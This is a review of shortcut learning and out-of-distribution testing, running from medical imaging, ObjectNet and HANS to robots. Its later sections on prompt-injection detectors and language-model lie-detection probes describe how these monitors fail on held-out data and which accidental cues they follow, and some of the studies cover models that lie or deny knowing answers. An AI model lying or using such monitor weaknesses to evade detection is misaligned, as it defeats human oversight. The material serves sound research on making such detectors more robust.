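DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspected that shortcuts also produced some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals. Since half of the original performance had already disappeared, they concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of it. They may well be right, but they showed only that the shared cues were available in both places and did not measure how much each cue contributed.

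Shortcuts based on ordinary medical practice are even more likely to still work at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital that collects its images in the same way. It would fail in an emergency department, where newly arrived patients don't have a tube yet.

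An external test set can be confounded too. In Ben Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the new images for each class also came from separate collections, so a source signature could have raised or lowered the score. Their attempt to adapt a model has the same weakness. They trained it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford, and it did better on new images from those two sources, but it may have learned only to distinguish the sources. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the adapted model uses medically relevant features.

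### X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much X-ray models lose when they move. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. They tested both at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The average AUC for the findings that each pair of data sets had in common was:

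| Model | NIH to Stanford, 8 findings | NIH to Hanoi, 10 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.829 → 0.893 |
| Vision transformer | 0.844 → 0.803 | 0.817 → 0.886 |

The models did slightly worse at Stanford and better in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the improvement. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label. Noisy labels count some correct answers as mistakes, so more accurate labels can raise a model's score. That increase could hide a modest drop caused by a shortcut, so a model that scores higher at a new hospital may still be using one.

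Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report much larger drops in performance. They trained seven network designs on each of four public collections (from NIH, Stanford, a Boston hospital and a Spanish hospital) and tested every network on all four. Networks trained on NIH images scored between 0.869 and 0.921 on NIH test images but between 0.484 and 0.538 on Stanford images, about what random guessing would score.

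Both studies tested NIH-trained models on Stanford's X-rays, so it is unclear why these results differ so much from Chapagai and colleagues'. The labels differed, since Rafferty and Rajan used labels that a program had extracted from Stanford's reports and Chapagai and colleagues used labels that radiologists had agreed on. But networks trained at Stanford scored between 0.742 and 0.848 against the extracted labels, so those labels can't be bad enough to reduce a good model to guessing. Differences in the choice of findings, training or image processing may matter more.

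Rafferty and Rajan's results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. When networks trained on Stanford's data were tested on Spain's, one design scored 0.543 and another 0.880. The researchers conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the network's design, but these two designs scored very differently on the same pair. Some of the difference may be chance, because they used only one random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues found that results varied when they retrained the same network with different seeds.

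X-ray images still carry signs of the collection they came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify an image's collection, and it was almost always right, even though they used only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front.

#### Thresholds that don't transfer

At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network was good at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it, with an AUC of more than 0.82. But with the threshold chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of the patients with fluid, compared with 42.4% at NIH. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, the networks usually made the opposite error and flagged too many patients. One network trained at NIH marked nearly every finding as present in nearly every Boston patient.

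A shortcut can shift a model's scores in this way, but so can a scanner that produces slightly darker images. In either case, choosing a new threshold on a local sample corrects the shift. Hospitals also need to know what share of alarms will be correct, which depends on how common the disease is locally.

#### Can a saliency map warn the doctor?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should use tools such as saliency maps to examine a model before any clinical use. Some systems also show doctors a map beside each prediction, in the hope that they will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues found little support for this hope. They checked 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, and the brightest point on the convolutional network's map was inside the outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative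 point, their mark was inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Even a map that points to the chest is weak evidence that the model's answer is right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this could separate correct alarms from false ones. For the convolutional network, this measure had an AUC of 0.484 at NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at all three sites. False alarms usually came from something in the chest that resembled disease.

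This means a doctor shouldn't take a sensible-looking map as evidence that a particular diagnosis is correct. It doesn't undermine DeGrave and colleagues' main result, because they used the maps to get ideas about which cues mattered across many images, and then tested some of those ideas by editing the images.

### Large pathology models still recognise the hospital

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue stained to make the cells visible, and each laboratory's stains look slightly different. Many recent systems for reading images of these slices start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on many tissue images, usually without labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and developers train smaller classifiers on the embeddings. If the embedding records which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on it could use that information.

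de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index over the whole set:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

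An index below 1 means that similar embeddings are more likely to share a centre than a cancer type. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84. A simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

De Jong and colleagues tested whether the centre an image came from affected how it was classified. They used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and examined its mistakes on two cancer types for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer should have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours. Staining and other traces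 of the centre had evidently led to wrong answers.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a demanding test because it can't ignore part of the embedding. A classifier that learns a weight for each number in the embedding could disregard the centre if the centre didn't predict the cancer type in its training data.

Later models have improved but still have this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on testing prostate cancer models, describes an analysis by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models, none of which was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Performance still dropped from one centre to another even when Kömen and colleagues both standardised the stain colours and adjusted the embeddings to remove differences between centres.

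## Photographing and writing test examples so that suspected cues vary freely

Testing an X-ray model at another hospital breaks some links between cues and labels but leaves others in place, and the developer doesn't choose which. A developer who suspects a particular cue can get a better test by collecting examples in which that cue no longer predicts the label.

### Randomised, reversed and crossed cues

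Suppose an army suspects that its tank detector uses the weather. It could *randomise* the cue by tossing a coin before each photograph to decide whether to wait for clouds. It could *reverse* the cue by photographing tanks only under blue skies and empty woods only under grey ones. Or it could *cross* the cue with the label by taking equal numbers of all four combinations and scoring them separately. If shape always identifies a tank, the scores would be:

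| Decision rule | Randomised | Reversed | Crossed, sky agrees with label | Crossed, sky conflicts with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sky | about 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guess | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

You can't tell from a single score on the randomised set whether a model relies on the sky or has learned nothing. The shortcut scores even lower when there are more labels, so with ten equally common labels and ten backgrounds, each background tied to one label in training, a model that relies on the background gets about 10% right.

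The reversed set does separate the two, because a model scores well below guessing only if it consistently uses the wrong cue. But the sky and the tanks are as completely confounded as in the original photographs, only in the opposite direction. A model trained or adjusted on the reversed set could learn the rule "blue sky means tank" and get a perfect score on it.

Crossing is the most informative design because it directly measures accuracy on agreeing and conflicting examples, but it needs the most planning because every extra cue multiplies the number of combinations to fill. Randomising scales better, and if the photographer records each cue's value, a developer can still score by subgroup afterwards.

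### ObjectNet

The best-known randomised test set is *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), a collection of household photographs. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from sites such as Flickr, where people post photographs that they want others to see, so chairs tend to stand upright in suitable rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 object rotations. These options give 600 combinations for each type of object, but the finished set has only about 160 photographs of each type, so it could not cover every combination.

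A worker chose an object from a list of ten names. A phone app then showed a rectangular block rotating into the assigned position, with its faces labeled as sides of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The worker took the object to the assigned room, lined it up with the block on the screen and photographed it. The app showed no example photographs, since these might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects.

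Of 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers, the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Many rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't own the object. The researchers also removed pictures from sites where many workers shared the same rooms, because the backgrounds would have repeated.

ImageNet has 113 of the 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on these shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to name the objects in the new pictures scored about 95%. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. It was more than three times the drop that Recht and colleagues found when they repeated ImageNet's own collection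 process.

#### Did the random arrangements cause the drop?

To see how much each assigned property mattered, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms for each class by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the rankings over classes. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, by about the same between the best and worst viewpoints, and by about 20 between the best and worst rotations. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level.

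Sorting rooms by score produces a best and a worst room even if the room makes no difference. With about 40 pictures per room in each class, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would separate the two by 10 points or more. Rotation and viewpoint probably matter, but the breakdown exaggerates how much of the drop they explain.

In a second experiment, Barbu and colleagues tested whether the network only needed some training on the new photographs. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. In earlier work on 11 other data sets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. So ObjectNet differs from ImageNet by more than an unfamiliar look that a network can quickly adjust to.

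#### Three rules for using it

ObjectNet has no training set. If one had been collected the same way, the two sets would have shared correlations that a large model can learn and a person can't see, as happens with every random split.

ObjectNet's terms also forbid adjusting a model's parameters on its pictures for any reason. A model tuned to ObjectNet might learn the dataset's own quirks, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles other photographs. The researchers made a one-time exception for their own retraining experiment.

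The remaining rule makes it possible to check whether ObjectNet pictures have leaked into a training set collected from the web. Every picture has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before they run a model. Anyone who posts a picture online has to keep the border, according to the licence terms quoted in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and colleagues had in mind an earlier case, in which researchers found that ImageNet overlapped with a popular set of bird photographs.

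#### Cropping the pictures

A photograph taken in a kitchen usually shows more than the labeled object. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that networks trained on pictures that mostly show one object were being tested on cluttered scenes. If the label was "banana", a network that named the table under it would be marked wrong.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave networks only the contents of the box. A fuller version of the analysis, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), reports that this recovered about 10 to 15 points of the published loss in accuracy. Borji's own code gave lower scores on the whole pictures, and there cropping added 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

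Borji estimated that even if cropping had added 30 points to the best published results, they would still have been at least 15 points below results on ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from the pictures and their labels. Borji found wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and a tennis racket and a shovel that people could hardly recognise.

Some of the accuracy that cropping recovers may have been lost to shortcuts. Cropping removes the background as well as the clutter, so it would also help a network that has learned to associate plates with tables and therefore misclassifies a plate on a bed. Borji's result shows that the surroundings lowered the networks' accuracy a lot, but it doesn't show why.

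#### Recent scores

The 2019 figures are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes for its largest model, against 85.4% on ImageNet. SigLIP 2, a rival model, scored 88.0% on ObjectNet and 85.0% on ImageNet. In both families, only the smallest models did worse on ObjectNet. The smallest Perception Encoder scored 71.9% there and 78.4% on ImageNet.

These pairs of scores don't measure a gap in the earlier sense, because the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet figures cover only the shared ones. The models also learned from billions of captioned web images rather than from ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet is a second test set for them too. Still, a model that classifies 88% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly can't depend much on cues such as a chair standing upright in a living room.

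### Sentences that defeat word matching

Writers can control a cue more tightly than photographers because they choose every word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models for natural language inference call a hypothesis true whenever all its words appear in the premise. A model following that rule would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer it from "The judge paid the actor".

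Even before any model was tested, there was reason to suspect that models trained on MultiNLI would learn the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. In the training set, 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap support this rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn those as a special case and keep the rule.

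Their test set, HANS, targets this rule and two narrower versions of it. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled in each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 pairs in all. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, whichever answer is correct, so a model that relies on this overlap gets half of HANS right and half wrong.

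That is close to what happened. The four models they tested had all done well on MultiNLI's own test. The best of them, BERT, had these average accuracies on HANS:

| Rule | Example where the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
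| Complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 100% | 16% |

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS was about 55%, close to chance. Its scores on the two halves of the dataset show that it almost always gave the same answer. It got none right when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too, so difficulty could explain the models' low scores on it. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%, while the same kind of workers averaged 92% on MultiNLI. But difficulty alone should have lowered the models' scores on both halves of HANS, and they failed on only one. The workers did about equally well on both (75% and 77%).

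McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, so they had failed earlier mainly because the training data lacked evidence against the rule, not because they couldn't learn word order.

To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, they also left some templates out of the extra training data. BERT handled some of the missing ones well and failed completely on others. The training data contained passive sentences only in pairs where the answer was "not entailed", and BERT gave that answer to every passive sentence in the test. The extra data had replaced one shortcut with another, which is a good reason for ObjectNet's ban on tuning.

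### Small edits by experts

Both ObjectNet and HANS require someone to name the cue. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a method that mostly avoids this. An expert edits an example from the original test set just enough to make a different answer correct. Any accidental cue that survives the edit now appears with both answers, whether or not the expert knew about it. The expert still needs to know the intended cue, because the edit has to change it.

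One edit changes "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reverses the order of two events. Another changes "dogs" to "cats" in a sentence describing a pair of photographs of two dogs. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. A model that relies only on a cue the edit didn't change gives the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a leading model on each. Every model did worse on the edited examples, by between 5 and 26 points. Results for five of the ten were:

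| Data set | Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| MATRES | Which event happened first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

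The last column shows what Gardner and colleagues call consistency. It requires a model to get several answers right instead of one, so it is lower than accuracy even when the model's mistakes are scattered at random. On IMDb, where each review has one edited version, unrelated mistakes would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%. The model's 77.8% is close to that, so it was less accurate on the edited reviews but didn't just keep giving its original answers.

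The grammar model in the last row scored 17.3%, below the 30% or so that unrelated mistakes would have given. It had to decide, for instance, which word "with" belongs to in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency". The answer is "talks" in the original and "demanded" in the edited version. According to Gardner and colleagues, the model has a fixed preference for one of the two words before "with" and makes little use of what comes after. They doubt that an ordinary test set would have revealed this, since any particular sequence of three words is rare.

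People's scores fell less than the models' on the edited examples. On four of the data sets, team members who hadn't written the edits took the test, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models.

The edits don't take long to make. Most took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take 17 to 50 hours, though each grammar example took about 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues advise against showing the experts a model's answers while they work, because that would bias the edits towards that model's particular weaknesses. They also stress that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule near an example but can't confirm that it has the right one, since the model might pass only because nobody tried the edit that would make it fail.

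Newer tests apply the same idea to pictures and captions. Random guessing would score 16.7% on *CompoSET* (2026), which is built from single edits. Five versions of CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, scored between 4.4% and 8.4%. Scores that far below guessing suggest that CLIP often prefers the same picture or caption regardless of what it is paired with.

### Crossing a robot's instructions with what it sees

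Researchers have recently used the crossed design in robotics, where it can show both how often a model fails and what it does when it fails. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Each model learned two tasks, and in training each task came with its own irrelevant visual cue. In one simulation, the instruction was to put a cube on the left or the right mat. The background was always brown for left and white for right, so a robot could succeed without using the instruction.

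The researchers then tested all four combinations of instruction and cue. In those where the cue didn't match the instruction, they counted successes and, separately, attempts at the task the cue suggested. They call the second figure the *shortcut rate*.

| Task | Cue | Model | Success, training combinations | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, simulated | Camera viewpoint | π<sub>0</sub> | 70% | 0% | 99% |
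| Bowl, simulated | Camera viewpoint | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Cube, simulated | Background | π<sub>0</sub> | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Cube, simulated | Background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup, real robot | Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup, real robot | Cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cup, real robot | Cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

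On the cube task, π<sub>0</sub> and SmolVLA have almost the same gap in success rate, more than 90 points, but success rates alone don't show that the two models failed in different ways. π<sub>0</sub> did what the background suggested every time. SmolVLA never did, and may have failed because the unfamiliar combination disturbed its movements.

On the real robot, strengthening the cue had a large effect. When only the colour of the cup matched the task, SmolVLA-V1, a variant with an older vision and language component, followed the colour in 17.5% of the crossed trials. After the researchers put a blue towel in the background of all the demonstrations with the purple cup, it followed the cues in every trial. These figures come from one trained copy of each model and 40 crossed trials, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

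Models trained on the same demonstrations also differed in whether they followed the background. On the cube task, SmolVLA never did, but a copy did so in all the crossed trials when the part that produces movements started from random weights. SmolVLA had apparently learned to use instructions from earlier training on other robot tasks.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried a remedy. During training, they taught a small added classifier to predict the task from the visual features while adjusting those features to make it fail, so that the instruction became the more dependable guide. On the bowl task, this raised π<sub>0</sub>'s success on crossed combinations from 0% to 48% and cut its shortcut rate from 99% to 0%. A related model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, still followed the viewpoint in one of three training runs. These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers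 chose the strength of the remedy using results on crossed combinations. ObjectNet's rule would have allowed this because it covers only a model's parameters, but the choice weakens a test in a similar way to fitting parameters on it.

### What the designer has to know

The main drawback of these tests is that somebody has to think of a cue before it can be varied. ObjectNet varies rooms, viewpoints and rotations, but Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that workers held some kinds of object more often than others and that some classes tend to have particular colours. A network could still use either cue. Contrast sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. An expert who rewrites "fails miserably" as "creates a deep connection" changes the review's tone as well as its verdict, so a model that only counts cheerful words would still pass.

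The examples can also be strange. Few people will need a model to recognise a chair lying on its side in a washroom, or to interpret the HANS sentence "The senators paid in the office danced". A low score on such cases shows that the model has learned the wrong rule, but not how often that rule will cause mistakes in practice.

A crossed test gives a developer half of what is needed to work that out. BERT got about 98% right on HANS when the overlap rules were right and 12% when they were wrong. Among MultiNLI's training pairs with complete overlap, the rule is right 89% of the time. If those pairs were otherwise like the ones in HANS, BERT would score

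0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 12% ≈ 89%

so on MultiNLI the shortcut would cost it very little. With text in which half of such pairs contradicted the rule, the same model would score 55%. The other half of the calculation is how often the cue misleads in actual use, and no designed test set can supply that, because its designer chose the proportion.

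## Holding out whole data sets when testing detectors and reward models

If several teams have already published data for the same task, there is a cheaper way to look for shortcuts than designing new examples, and it doesn't depend on naming a cue. Researchers call it *leave-one-data-set-out* testing. For a pool of K data sets, it works like this:

1. Train a model on K − 1 of the data sets.
2. Test it on the one left out.
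3. Repeat until every data set has been left out once, which takes K models.
4. Compare the results with ordinary cross-validation on the same pool.

Ordinary *cross-validation* mixes all the data sets together, divides the mixture at random into parts (usually five), trains on all but one part and tests on the remaining one, then repeats this until each part has been tested on. Because this is a random split repeated several times, the training data nearly always includes other examples from the same data set as each test example. The cross-validation score therefore serves as the original test score, and each data set held out whole serves as a second test set.

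F1 scores are hard to compare across data sets because they depend on how common a label is. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of programs that detect facial movements, compares five data sets. A raised upper lip appears in 59% of one and 1% of another. If a detector caught 80% of raised lips and wrongly flagged 10% of other faces in both, its F1 would be 0.86 on the first and 0.15 on the second. AUC avoids this problem, but it can't be calculated for a data set with only one label. Researchers then report accuracy for each left-out set, or pool the scores from all K models and calculate one AUC.

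### Pools in which the data set gives away the label

Cross-validation is least reliable when some of the pooled data sets contain only positive examples and others only negative ones. A model can then classify examples by recognizing their source, as with the early COVID-19 X-rays. This shortcut stops helping when a whole data set is held out, and it can even cause errors. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, a held-out set of attacks sent by email will look harmless to the model too.

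Security data often has this structure, because people who collect attacks rarely collect ordinary messages in the same format. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two data sets that shared a system prompt. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both.

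The classifiers were *probes*, small classifiers whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole data sets were held out. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The score of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks. A rule based only on which data set a prompt came from would have an AUC of about 0.97, judging from the data sets' sizes and shares of malicious prompts. The activations contained that information, since another classifier identified the data set from them with 96.6% accuracy.

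Six of the data sets came with official test examples, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new examples from a familiar data set with accuracy when the whole data set was left out:

| Data set | Share malicious | Familiar data set | Left-out data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
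| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The largest drop was on Jayavibhav, which has equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, so single-label data sets can't fully explain the drops. The average gap on five mixed data sets was 12.5 points. Mixed data sets may also have their own confounds.

Part of the gap may come from pooling scores across the left-out sets. A different classifier scores each set, so if one tends to give higher scores than another, pooling them distorts the ranking. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between left-out sets, which could have lowered the accuracies in the table. For one version of the classifier, Fomin calculated the AUC within each mixed set, which avoids both problems. The AUC averaged 0.867, so there was probably a real loss in performance as well.

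The results also varied a lot between language models. At the standard threshold, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent data set, while a classifier built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99.

Other studies of these detectors report similar or larger drops. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on familiar data and lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on outside data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test made up mostly of three attack types missing from training. In the random split, however, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so near-copies may explain some of the perfect score.

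### Measuring how much a feature depends on one data set

To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one recognisable concept. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight. Fomin's *coefficient retention* measures how much of that weight survives when any one data set is missing:

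r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> )

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j after training on the whole pool, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight after training without data set i. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 and its lowest weight with any one data set left out is 1.8, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one of the data sets lowers the weight to 0.06, its retention is 0.03. A negative value means that the weight changed sign when a data set was left out, so the feature went from being evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse.

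Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The share on Llama would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look useful. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

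But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one data set contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognises this attack will also lose its weight when that data set is left out. Deleting the 14 suspect features from the Llama classifier lowered the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

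Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last one below on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out sets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the data set | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Giving examples from small data sets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
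| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | about 0 |
| Deleting the suspect features | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Evidently, some of the information that identifies a data set also helps identify attacks. InjecAgent hides its attacks in the output of software tools. If no other data set in the pool has harmless tool output in the same format, a classifier can't learn which part of the pattern is the attack. Collecting those harmless examples would probably help more than another training method.

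### Lie detectors that follow other cues

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is lying, which usually means asserting something it believes to be false. Each data set of lies tends to contain one kind of lie, so a probe that has learned something general about lying should also work on data sets it was not trained on.

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test this. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven data sets with 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on other data did about as well as guessing on most of the seven. In the hardest data set, models deny knowing an answer they know. One probe had an AUC of 0.12 on that set, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

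The hardest data set also has an accidental cue. For one model, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and a rule that checks only whether an answer denies knowing something has an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues built a new detector that improved on this set, but mostly by relying on the wording of denials. When they compared only lies and honest answers with identical words, its advantage disappeared on two of the four models and nearly did on a third.

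#### Is the information missing?

A probe could fail on a new data set because the activations there contain no usable sign of lying. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested simple probes on four of the benchmark's data sets. Probes trained on other data had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.84, while probes trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half had AUCs between 0.75 and 1.00. So the activations differ between lies and honest answers. But a probe trained on half of a data set can learn that data set's shortcuts, so the higher scores don't show how well it detects lying.

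Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found better evidence that the training data contained a usable cue. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other data sets, where its AUCs were 0.61, 0.71 and 0.87. When they retrained it on the same data but let it use only 8 to 15 of the main directions in which the activations vary, its AUC rose by more than 0.2 on the two harder data sets. They needed labelled examples from the new data sets to choose the directions, so this isn't a practical remedy by itself, but it shows that the original probe had relied on the wrong directions when better ones were available.

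Lies may also differ too much for one probe to catch them all. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the best single probe raised AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), one probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study did well on every kind. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUCs of only about 0.55 on two of those kinds, one of which was agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. However, the combined probe's training data included every kind, so its success is a cross-validation result and may not extend to a new kind of lie.

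#### Which cues did the probes follow?

To find out, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Each of their three test sets reverses a suspected cue, so a probe that follows it has an AUC well below 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Suspected cue | Why it usually goes with truth | AUCs of earlier probes | Earlier versions below 0.5 | New probe |
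|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the model finds the answer | Training makes honest answers more likely | 0.40 to 1.00 | 1 of 9 | 1.00 |
| What the character that the model is playing believes | The character is normally the usual assistant | 0.00 to 1.00 | 1 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Whether the answer complies with instructions | Developers train models to be honest, so a lie breaks a rule | 0.03 to 0.96 | 8 of 9 | 1.00 |

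Every earlier probe failed at least one test. The only one that passed the compliance test had an AUC of 0 on the test of the character's beliefs, meaning it ranked every lie as more truthful than every true answer.

The new probe's perfect scores are less surprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break these links. A separate test, in which models play characters with false beliefs, is more informative. The new probe's AUC was 0.98 whether or not the choice of character revealed the label. One earlier probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the character no longer revealed it.

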